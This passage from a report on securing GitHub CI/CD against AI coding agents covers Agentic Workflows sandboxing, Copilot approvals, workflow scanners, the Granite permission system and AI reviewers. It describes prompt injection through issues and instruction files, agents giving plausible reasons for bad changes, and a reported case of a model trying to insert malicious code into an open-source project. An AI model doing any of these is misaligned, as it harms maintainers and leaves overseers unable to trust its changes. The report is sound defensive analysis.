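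These rules could also have helped at Nx, where the attacker used a stolen workflow token to start the publishing workflow. GitHub lists the abuse of manual triggers among the attacks the rules disrupt. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, September 2026) describes the change as separating write access from the ability to run workflows.

GitHub has also added at least one new approval. TechRepublic reports in *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* that GitHub now stops runs that look suspicious until the repository's owner approves them. This uses a person's attention better than requiring approval for every run, provided that GitHub stops the right ones.

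### Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, relies much less on approval. It entered public preview in June 2026 and became generally available on October 28. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports that it covers every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan. The system can run Copilot, Claude, Codex or Gemini.

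The developer writes a text file in Markdown, a simple format for documents. GitHub's *How They Work* gives this outline:

```markdown
---
on: ...
permissions: ...
tools: ...
---
# Natural Language Instructions
Analyze this issue and provide helpful triage comments...
```

The settings between the dashed lines specify what starts the agent, what it may access and which tools it has. The rest of the file describes the task in plain English. A command then compiles the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow, whose name ends in `.lock.yml`, and the developer adds both files to the repository.

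The compiled workflow runs the agent in a container, an isolated part of the machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent can read the repository's issues, pull requests and code through a read-only connection, and it can reach only internet addresses a firewall allows. What GitHub (2026) calls an integrity filter also limits which GitHub content the agent sees. In March, GitHub had said it was planning controls based on who wrote each item.

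The agent also never receives the API key for its model. A separate proxy program holds the key and forwards the agent's requests to the model's provider. This solves much of the problem RyotaK raised about API keys, because an agent misled by a malicious issue can still use the model but has no key to leak.

Writing works differently from reading. Suppose the agent's task is to answer new issues and, where it can, propose a fix:

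1. The agent reads the issue and asks to post a comment and open a pull request. GitHub saves both requests without carrying them out.
2. After the agent stops, a filter removes any kind of action that the workflow's author didn't allow.
3. Another check enforces the author's limits on quantity, such as three pull requests per run.
4. Further checks remove secrets and unwanted content, such as web addresses.
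5. A threat-detection job scans the proposed changes, and a separate job with write access applies what is left.

GitHub calls these requests "safe outputs". It also logs the agent's network traffic and tool use so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. The checks in steps 2 to 4 follow fixed rules, so an attacker can't get an exception by writing a persuasive issue. But they mostly limit the kind and number of actions. If the author allows pull requests, a misled agent can still propose a bad one, and only the threat-detection job or a reviewer is likely to notice. GitHub's preview announcement doesn't give a detection rate for that job.

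The protections also depend on the settings. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), they don't cover write permissions that an author grants directly or custom jobs the author adds. An agent that writes one of these workflow files could therefore weaken it as it could any other workflow. Projects that call Claude or another agent through an older kind of workflow get none of these protections until they switch.

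Plain English makes the task easier to review but can hide what access the workflow has. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* advises people to treat prompts as code and to read the compiled file for the actual permissions. Many reviewers will probably read only the English, because the outline above is seven lines long and the compiled file has to include the container, the firewall and the separate write job.

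Some approvals in GitHub's tools don't restrict the agent. In July 2026, GitHub Issues began letting agents suggest changes, such as a new label, with a confidence level, and holding the less certain ones for a person to approve. GitHub (2026) calls these approvals "a workflow convenience, not a security control," because an agent with permission to change issues can make the change directly. Maintainers could mistake them for approvals that GitHub enforces.

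### Copilot's new powers in 2026

GitHub's changelog, its public list of product changes, shows Copilot taking over more of the steps between a proposed change and a merge.

| Date (2026) | Change | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| July 10 | Agentic autofix (preview): Copilot repairs flaws that a scanner has found | A person assigns the alert and gets a draft to review |
| August 27 | Copilot gives its own agent's pull requests a full review | Automatic reviews depend on the project's settings |
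| September 1 | Copilot's approval can count toward merging (preview) | Off by default; administrators can limit it by file path |
| September 11 | Copilot closes its own review comments once a new commit addresses them | Copilot decides whether the commit does so |
| October 15 | AI Scan looks for flaws in Terraform, shell scripts and other files | Can't block a merge; skips pull requests from forks |
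| October 26 | A model decides which of Copilot's requests for permission need a person | Companies can turn it off |

The September 1 change is the most important for infrastructure files. Many projects require one or more approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready. The opinion has no effect on its own, but if an administrator turns on approvals, Copilot can submit one that counts toward the required number. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.

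A company can turn off Copilot's approvals everywhere or leave the choice to individual repositories, and a repository's administrators can choose which files Copilot may approve. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, suggests letting it approve documentation and test data but leaving login and payment code to people. People should also approve changes to workflows, the scripts that workflows call, Terraform files and database rules.

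A rule that let Copilot approve documentation changes by allowing every Markdown file would also cover CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, the instruction files that were the most effective route for attackers in Isbarov and colleagues' tests. It would also cover the source files of Agentic Workflows, which are Markdown documents with permissions at the top. Listing particular folders would be safer than allowing a file type.

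Agentic autofix handles an earlier step. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) describes how somebody assigns an alert to Copilot, which reads the relevant files, writes a fix and reruns the scan. Copilot can try again if the alert remains, and then opens a draft pull request. The fix usually takes two to four minutes. Rerunning the scan is a useful test, but the experiments on cloud files showed that a repair can clear an alert without removing the danger, so a reviewer still has to consider what the rule was meant to prevent.

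AI Scan covers Terraform, which CodeQL doesn't. But its findings are advisory and can't make a check fail, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026). GitHub may have chosen this because false alarms would hold up too many merges. As a result, a project can't use an AI Scan warning to block a merge, even though it can now count Copilot's approval toward one. AI Scan also skips pull requests from Dependabot and from forks, which most strangers use to contribute.

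The October 26 change, called assisted permissions, applies while a developer works with Copilot. Previously, developers could either have Copilot request approval before running a command, opening a file path or visiting a web address, or allow everything. In the new mode, a language model screens each request, approving those it classifies as clearly safe and leaving the rest to the developer (GitHub, 2026). Companies can forbid the allow-everything mode and keep the assisted one, which would be an improvement for developers who had been allowing everything to avoid the prompts.

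### Fewer prompts, and one company at every step

The argument for these powers is partly about speed, since a flaw that is fixed sooner is open to attackers for less time. GitHub reported in *Copilot Autofix for CodeQL code scanning alerts is now generally available* (2024), which introduced the older autofix, that developers fixed flaws three times faster with a suggested fix, and twelve times faster for one common database flaw.

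The other argument is that if a model answers the routine requests, a person can think harder about the few that remain. People who get the same harmless question all day stop reading it, a problem known as approval fatigue. Suppose Copilot makes 500 requests in a week, five of them dangerous, and the model approves 90% of the safe ones and one of the dangerous ones. The developer sees about 54 requests instead of 500, but one dangerous command runs without anyone seeing the request. Assuming the developer rejects the other four, this is safer if they would have approved two of the five when faced with all 500, but less safe if they would have caught all five.

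Approval fatigue is another reason not to rely on these approvals. Around the end of 2025, Khan predicted that developers would tire of approving Copilot's workflow runs and automate the approvals, perhaps with a superficial check by a language model, so that only the first prompt would get any real review. Within months, GitHub offered a setting that removes the approval without adding another check. Assisted permissions are closer to what Khan described, but they cover commands in a developer's session, not workflow runs.

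The most serious objection is that one company's system can now handle almost every step. Copilot can write a change, GitHub's scanners can check it, and Copilot can review it, revise it, close its own comments and approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced full reviews for the Copilot agent's pull requests five days before approvals arrived, and GitHub mentions no exception for these pull requests in the approval announcement. If the rules require only one approval, a change could apparently meet them without anyone but Copilot having read it. (A person or an automatic rule would still have to merge it.)

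The steps use more than one program. CodeQL follows written rules, so it may catch what a language model misses. Copilot also offers models from several companies, so one model may write a change and another review it. But the writer and the reviewer may read the same misleading text in an issue or an instruction file. If something goes wrong, outsiders may not be able to tell which step failed. After the Snowflake flaw, GitHub and Wiz disagreed about what Copilot had checked, and only GitHub had the logs.

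Smith points out that Copilot isn't accountable for a mistake the way a colleague is. This matters more for a workflow file than for a typo. Someone who approved a dangerous trigger can explain what they checked, learn from the incident and review the next file differently. But many of the agents' pull requests in mid-2025 had no visible human review, and for those projects a Copilot review would add a check rather than replace one.

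### The missing accuracy figures

Whether Copilot should approve anything depends on how often it approves a bad change. GitHub's announcements of Copilot approvals and assisted permissions don't give an error rate, and the figures for autofix measure speed. GitHub (2025) reported that CodeQL's checks for workflow files had found more than 800,000 potential vulnerabilities in over 158,000 repositories. It didn't report how many were real or how many the checks had missed.

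GitHub may soon have better data on Copilot's false alarms. Since August 2026, developers who close a Copilot comment can mark it as "Incorrect", and GitHub uses this feedback to improve the product. This feedback won't show how often Copilot fails to flag a dangerous line, which is the error that matters most for approvals. To measure that, GitHub or an outside team could plant known flaws in pull requests, such as a missing permissions line or an unsafe trigger, and count how many Copilot approves. The test should also include pull requests that Copilot wrote, and human reviewers as busy as typical maintainers should review the same changes.

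## Ways to check more agent changes with limited reviewer time

Suppose agents open 1,000 pull requests a month in a company's repositories. At the 7.1% rate Ghaleb measured, about 71 of them change a CI/CD file. If a careful review takes 30 minutes, one person can check those 71 in about 36 hours, roughly a week's work. Checking all 1,000 would take 500 hours, or about three people working full time for the month.

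Even a small team therefore seems able to review the riskiest files closely. But the 30 minutes is an assumption, the 7.1% comes from 2025 data, and the estimate is useful only if the dangerous changes are in those 71 pull requests.

### How far the estimate holds

The share varies a lot between projects. Among the projects where agents changed any YAML files, the median was three such file changes and the maximum was 3,589, so each team needs its own count. The workload can also grow while the share stays the same. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. If the company's pull requests doubled too, the same review would take 71 hours.

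No study behind these figures timed the review of a workflow change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 practitioners ranked eight review activities by how long each takes. For agents' pull requests, writing feedback moved down the ranking, and coordinating with others, including the person who prompted the agent, moved up slightly. The researchers conclude that AI authorship mainly changes how reviewers gain confidence in a change, rather than adding effort everywhere. But rankings can't show whether total review time increased.

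*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) apparently drew on the same 239 people. Respondents said a pull request took less effort to review if it had a narrow scope, a reason that fit the project, evidence of testing beyond the automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. The paper also cites Zhong and colleagues, who found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code.

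Reviewing an update to one pinned action probably takes less than thirty minutes, but a new release workflow probably takes longer because the reviewer also has to look up its scripts, secrets and settings. At an hour each, the 71 reviews would take 71 hours.

People already do some of that work. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the average project over their whole study period, people left 34.5% of the agents' merged pull requests unreviewed. At that rate, about 24 of the 71 would need a new review, which adds 12 hours at 30 minutes each. The others already get some review, but often only from the developer who started the agent.

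### Ordinary files that workflows run

The larger problem is that the estimate covers only the files that CI/CD services read directly. A workflow that runs a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain, and one that installs packages follows the project's package settings. An agent can therefore change what a workflow does without editing the workflow file.

Under Soualhi and Suleiman's wider definition of infrastructure files, reviewers would need to check 89 to 98 of the 1,000 pull requests, which would take up to 49 hours. That definition excludes test files, which they put in a separate category, and package settings, which they counted as application configuration or general maintenance. Another 17.7% to 25.4% of the agents' pull requests contained only maintenance changes, which include documentation, package lockfiles, general settings and utility code. Reviewing all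 of these as well would bring the total to between 130 and 180 hours and would still leave out application changes that also alter tests.

Much of that time would go to harmless documentation. Projects can save reviewer time by letting most of these files run only where they can do little damage. If the test job has a read-only token and no secrets, an altered test script can still produce a false pass, but there is little for it to steal. An agent's branch is often in the project's own repository, as Copilot's is, so GitHub's restrictions on forks don't apply and the project has to set these limits itself. Jobs that publish or deploy need credentials, so the scripts they call belong on the list of files that a person reviews.

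### Nine scanners compared

Static scanners can read every workflow change. Fares and colleagues, who sorted workflow weaknesses into the ten classes described earlier, also tested how well scanners find them. They narrowed 30 candidates to nine that were open source, maintained and able to run on an ordinary computer, then ran those on 2,722 workflows from 388 popular repositories owned by large technology companies.

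Four of the scanners are general: actionlint, poutine, scorecard and zizmor. Only zizmor has rules for all ten classes. Semgrep looks for script injection and dangerous triggers, and ggshield looks for exposed secrets. The remaining three, frizbee, pinny and scharf, look only for actions that a workflow doesn't pin to an exact version.

The table shows how many findings five of the scanners reported on the same workflows. A dash means the scanner has no rule for that class.

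| Weakness | actionlint | poutine | scorecard | semgrep | zizmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script injection | 31 | 107 | 5 | 255 | 1,778 |
| Privileged trigger | – | 201 | 16 | 15 | 196 |
| Excessive permissions | 24 | 47 | 2,349 | – | 2,296 |
| Unverified build outputs | – | 125 | – | – | 3,620 |
| Known vulnerable components | – | 121 | – | – | 0 |
| Unpinned dependencies | – | – | 11,347 | – | 2,003 |

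Most of the differences between the tools' results come from how each tool defines a problem. Zizmor reports almost any value that a workflow inserts into a command, including values outsiders can't control. Scorecard reports every workflow that lacks a permissions line at the top, while poutine checks permissions only in high-risk situations. Poutine and zizmor report about the same number of privileged triggers, even though poutine looks for a trigger combined with a risky step and zizmor looks for the trigger alone.

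To measure accuracy, Fares and colleagues labeled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, 330 of them unpinned dependencies. They then calculated each scanner's precision, the share of its warnings that were right, and its recall, the share of the real weaknesses that it found. For script injection, privileged triggers and excessive permissions together, the general scanners that cover all three did as follows:

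| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 61% | 60% |
| zizmor | 40% | 71% |
| poutine | 40% | 4% |

Going by its recall, Poutine found about two of the 52 weaknesses in these classes. Semgrep found 57% of the script injections, and 73% of its injection warnings were correct. These figures are rough because the sample had only three privileged triggers and 14 script injections, which were in five workflows. The sample also had no misleading conditions like the one at Snowflake.

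The scanners take little time to run. On a laptop, seven of the nine took less than half a second for a typical workflow, ggshield about a second and semgrep 28 seconds. Sorting through the warnings takes people longer. Zizmor reported an average of 3.7 findings per workflow and poutine 0.2, so if each of the 71 pull requests changed one similar workflow, a reviewer would have about 260 warnings to sort from zizmor and 16 from poutine. Showing only the warnings that a change adds would shorten both lists. Frizbee, pinny and scharf can also write the fix for unpinned actions.

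Fares and colleagues recommend actionlint and poutine as a minimum, then one of the three pinning tools, and semgrep only for the most thorough setup because it is slow. That order suits a team that wants few warnings. But it would give little early protection to a project that mainly fears attacks by strangers, because actionlint and poutine missed nearly all the weaknesses in the three classes above. A 28-second wait is also short compared with a 30-minute review, so it seems reasonable to add semgrep or zizmor from the start.

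The comparison leaves out CodeQL, which scanned the Snowflake change, because one component needed to run it locally isn't open source. Projects that run agents in workflows also need a separate check for prompt injection, because the ten classes don't include it.

### What a scanner can decide from one file

A workflow file shows which events start a job, whether it inserts an outsider's text into a command, and whether it pins its actions. The danger also depends on facts that are not in the file.

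| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Does a stranger's text become part of a command? | The workflow file, unless a called script does it |
| What can the workflow token do? | The file if it has a permissions line, otherwise the repository's settings |
| Who can start the job? | The file, the organization's policies and any checks built into the action |
| What can a named secret reach? | The service that issued it |
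| Does an old copy of the workflow still exist? | The project's other branches |

A scanner that checks only the workflow file can't determine what access a job gets when the permissions line is missing, because that depends on the repository's default. Warning about every missing line causes false alarms in repositories where the default is read-only, while never warning misses repositories like Nx, which still had the old read/write default.

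Projects can remove some of this guesswork by requiring a permissions line in every workflow. Once a workflow declares any permission, GitHub sets the undeclared ones to none. A scanner can enforce the requirement without knowing the default permissions.

The same approach could work for limits on who may start an agent. In *GHAgentCI*, only 55% of the 327 agent workflows that used `pull_request_target` restricted who could start them. The researchers warn that their data on these restrictions can't show whether a workflow is safe, and the action it runs may have its own check. But a project could require the restriction to appear in the workflow file, where both scanners and reviewers could check it.

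### Granite: permissions for each step

Even a careful permissions line covers a whole job, so Moazen and colleagues built Granite to set permissions for each step and enforce them while the workflow runs. It works as follows:

1. A separate controller program keeps the real workflow token. Each step receives a temporary identifier instead, which stops working when the step ends.
2. When a step sends a request to GitHub, the request passes through the controller, which uses the identifier to recognize the step.
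3. The controller works out which permission the request needs and looks it up in the policy for that step.
4. If the policy allows the request, the controller replaces the identifier with the real token and forwards it. Otherwise, it refuses the request and records the refusal in the log.

If a step bypasses the controller, GitHub rejects the identifier. In the earlier example of a job that comments on pull requests, the policy would let the `changed-files` step read pull requests but not approve them. An attacker who controlled that step and tried to approve a pull request would get an error.

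Granite has an observation mode that lets all requests through and records which permissions each step uses. The developer then reviews the record and turns it into a policy, rather than writing one from scratch. The workflow file doesn't change.

An estimated 46.3% of jobs are overprivileged, meaning Granite could tighten their permissions. The estimate uses a public list of the permissions that common actions need, and it counts a job if any step gets a permission that only another step needs. Moazen and colleagues ran 39 of these jobs and confirmed the excess in 38, but only 14 remained once they ignored permission to read things that are already public, which hardly matters. If the same proportion applied to all the overprivileged jobs, Granite would make a meaningful difference to about a sixth of all jobs. This is only a rough guide, because the team chose the 39 jobs to cover many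 different actions.

The team studied 42 jobs with unneeded write access. These jobs averaged six steps, of which about one needed write access. Granite removed it from the others, or about 83.3% of the steps that had it. The team also altered actions in ten jobs to misuse their permissions, and most of the altered actions also tried to get around Granite. All ten attacks worked on GitHub's ordinary software, and Granite blocked them all.

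Granite made steps take 7.9% longer on average, or about five extra seconds for a step that takes a minute. In observation mode, the average slowdown was 16.5%. To test compatibility, the team ran 48 jobs that used 127 different actions. With Granite, 39 jobs ran normally. Another eight failed with or without it, and one failed only under Granite because it needed a kind of access to the host machine that Granite deliberately blocks.

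A project has to run its jobs on its own machines to use Granite, because GitHub doesn't let outsiders modify the machines it hosts. Granite also protects only the workflow token, not publishing keys or cloud credentials, and it would not have protected Snowflake's Jira token. A malicious step can still alter files that a later step commits with legitimate permission.

Agents that frequently edit workflows would also create more work. Granite's policies identify a step partly by its position in the job, so a developer has to observe the job again after its structure changes, and someone then has to review the new policy. If an action was already malicious during the observation, its misuse would appear in the record as normal behavior, and a hurried reviewer could approve it.

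GitHub has planned limits that would cover more than the token. In its March roadmap, GitHub (2026) described tying secrets to a specific workflow, branch or environment, so that a modified or unexpected workflow wouldn't receive them. It also described a firewall that would block connections to addresses a company hasn't approved, even if an attacker took full control of the machine running the job. GitHub aimed to preview the secret restrictions by September and the firewall by December. Both are relevant to the theft of the npm token at Nx.

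### What a second AI reviewer finds

Many teams already use AI to review agents' changes. Duma and colleagues found that, in projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests had only AI reviewers, compared with 52.9% of people's.

Chen and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer that blocks a bad change has found the right problem. They used pull requests with a known vulnerability and recorded separately whether the reviewer blocked the change and whether it named that vulnerability. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked 24 of 31 pull requests, but it named the vulnerability in only 16 and blocked the other eight for something else.

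CodeRabbit named the flaw in 13 of the 17 cases where it was something visible in the code. When the flaw was a missing check, CodeRabbit blocked the change in nine of 14 cases and named the missing check in three. It named no flaws in the seven cases where the evidence was outside the files that the pull request changed.

Blocking a change for the wrong reason can still help if a person investigates and notices the real flaw. It helps less when an agent wrote the change, because the agent would probably fix the reported problem and ask for another review, which might pass with the real flaw still there.

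Chen and colleagues' own system, PRGuard, gathers related code from the rest of the repository, then tests each suspected flaw against it. With a DeepSeek model, it named 22 of the 31 vulnerabilities, including nine of the 14 missing checks. But PRGuard had originally discovered 12 of the 31, which favors it. On the other 19, each system got 12 right, based on subtraction from the published totals. Gathering more context may well help, but this comparison is weak evidence that it does.

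The benchmark covers software vulnerabilities in general, so the rates may not apply to workflow files. The pattern is still worrying because many workflow flaws are also omissions. An AI reviewer would probably do better if the team gave it the repository's settings along with the change.

CodeQL had rules that applied to 21 of the 31 cases, but it found none of the vulnerabilities. An AI reviewer can therefore find flaws that a scanner has no rule for, and both are worth having.

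### Four policies side by side

The table compares four ways to handle the 1,000 monthly pull requests. The last two columns are judgments based on the evidence above and the earlier incidents.

| Policy | Main cost | Most likely to stop | Most likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review chosen by file | About 36 hours a month, more with a longer list | Access that the task doesn't need | Scripts outside the list; settings the reviewer doesn't open |
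| Mandatory scanning | Minutes of computing, plus time to sort warnings | Known patterns such as script injection | Valid but unnecessary access; flaws without a rule |
| Second AI reviewer | Usage fees, plus time to check its comments | Visible mistakes that no rule covers | Missing checks; flaws that depend on other files |
| Limits on what workflows can reach | Setup, plus repairs when a limit breaks a job | Much of the damage from any flaw, noticed or not | Misuse of access that the job really needs |

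Limits on what each job can access should come first because they still work when everyone has missed a flaw. They also make review quicker, since a reviewer can spend less time on a job that has no secrets and can't write to anything. Limits protect the release job less well because it must be able to publish. Requiring a person to approve each release, as Nx chose to do, helps protect that job.

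Scanning every change takes little effort, so the team can add it in any case. A scanner can find known flaws, and it can also confirm that each workflow still has its permissions line and that a change hasn't added a trigger or a secret. The team can use the results to decide how long a person should review each change. Suppose 40 of the 71 changes leave triggers, permissions and secrets alone, and a reviewer gives these ten minutes each and the other 31 changes 45 minutes each. The total is about 30 hours, which is less than before, even though the riskier changes get 50% more time. The 40/31 split is invented, since no study has measured it.

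Whether a change needs review should depend on which file it modifies, since AI labels are unreliable. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required a person's involvement. Disclosure can help a reviewer know what to ask, but a review rule that depends on it would miss changes from anyone who doesn't disclose.

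Reviewers also need to check an agent's stated reason for a change. Rahman and colleagues' respondents wanted a clear reason for each change, but an agent can write a convincing one for a bad change. *Incident Report*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in August 2026, describes an Anthropic model that tried during testing to put malicious code into a real open-source project, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its change. For a workflow, the reviewer can compare the stated purpose with the trigger, permissions and secrets in the file. For example, a job that checks titles does not need permission to write to the repository.

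The AI reviewer is most useful as an extra source of questions. GitHub's path limits can stop the AI's approval from counting for the files on the list.

Adding checks reduces the risk less than simple multiplication suggests. If semgrep finds 57% of script injections and a person finds half of the rest, about 21% get through. But a person who sees a clean scan may read less carefully, as may have happened at Snowflake, and let more through. A limit on the job's access doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads.

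### Developers who work around the checks

Strict checks can backfire if people avoid them, and there are signs that people do. Teams wanted to waive the approval for Copilot's workflow runs because waiting for it slowed them down. Fares and colleagues warn that developers may turn off a scanner that delays their work too much.

Some workarounds would look like ordinary changes. If only the workflow folder needs approval, a developer in a hurry can move a command from the workflow into a script in another folder. An agent might do the same while tidying up, without trying to avoid review.

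This is a good argument against requiring close review of all 1,000 pull requests, but a weaker one against reviewing 71. A team is more likely to tolerate a wait that affects one change in 14, especially if someone is responsible for responding within a few hours. The access limits also still apply when a tired reviewer approves a change without reading it, as long as those limits are set in a policy that the change can't edit.

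Teams can also find out what a rule would break before they enforce it. GitHub's rules on who may start workflows have an evaluate mode, which records the runs that a rule would have blocked but lets them continue. Granite's observation mode does something similar for permissions. Administrators can then fix the affected legitimate jobs before enforcing the rule, so that it doesn't cause releases to fail.

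Some exceptions will still be necessary. TechRepublic advises that every use of the option to fetch a fork's code unsafely should have a documented purpose, an owner and a risk review. It also advises maintainers to pass unclear cases to someone else rather than approve them to clear the queue. The studies here didn't measure how often strict checks lead people to bypass them, but a team can count its exceptions and track how long changes wait. If both are rising, it should shorten the list of files or add reviewers before people start approving changes without checking them.
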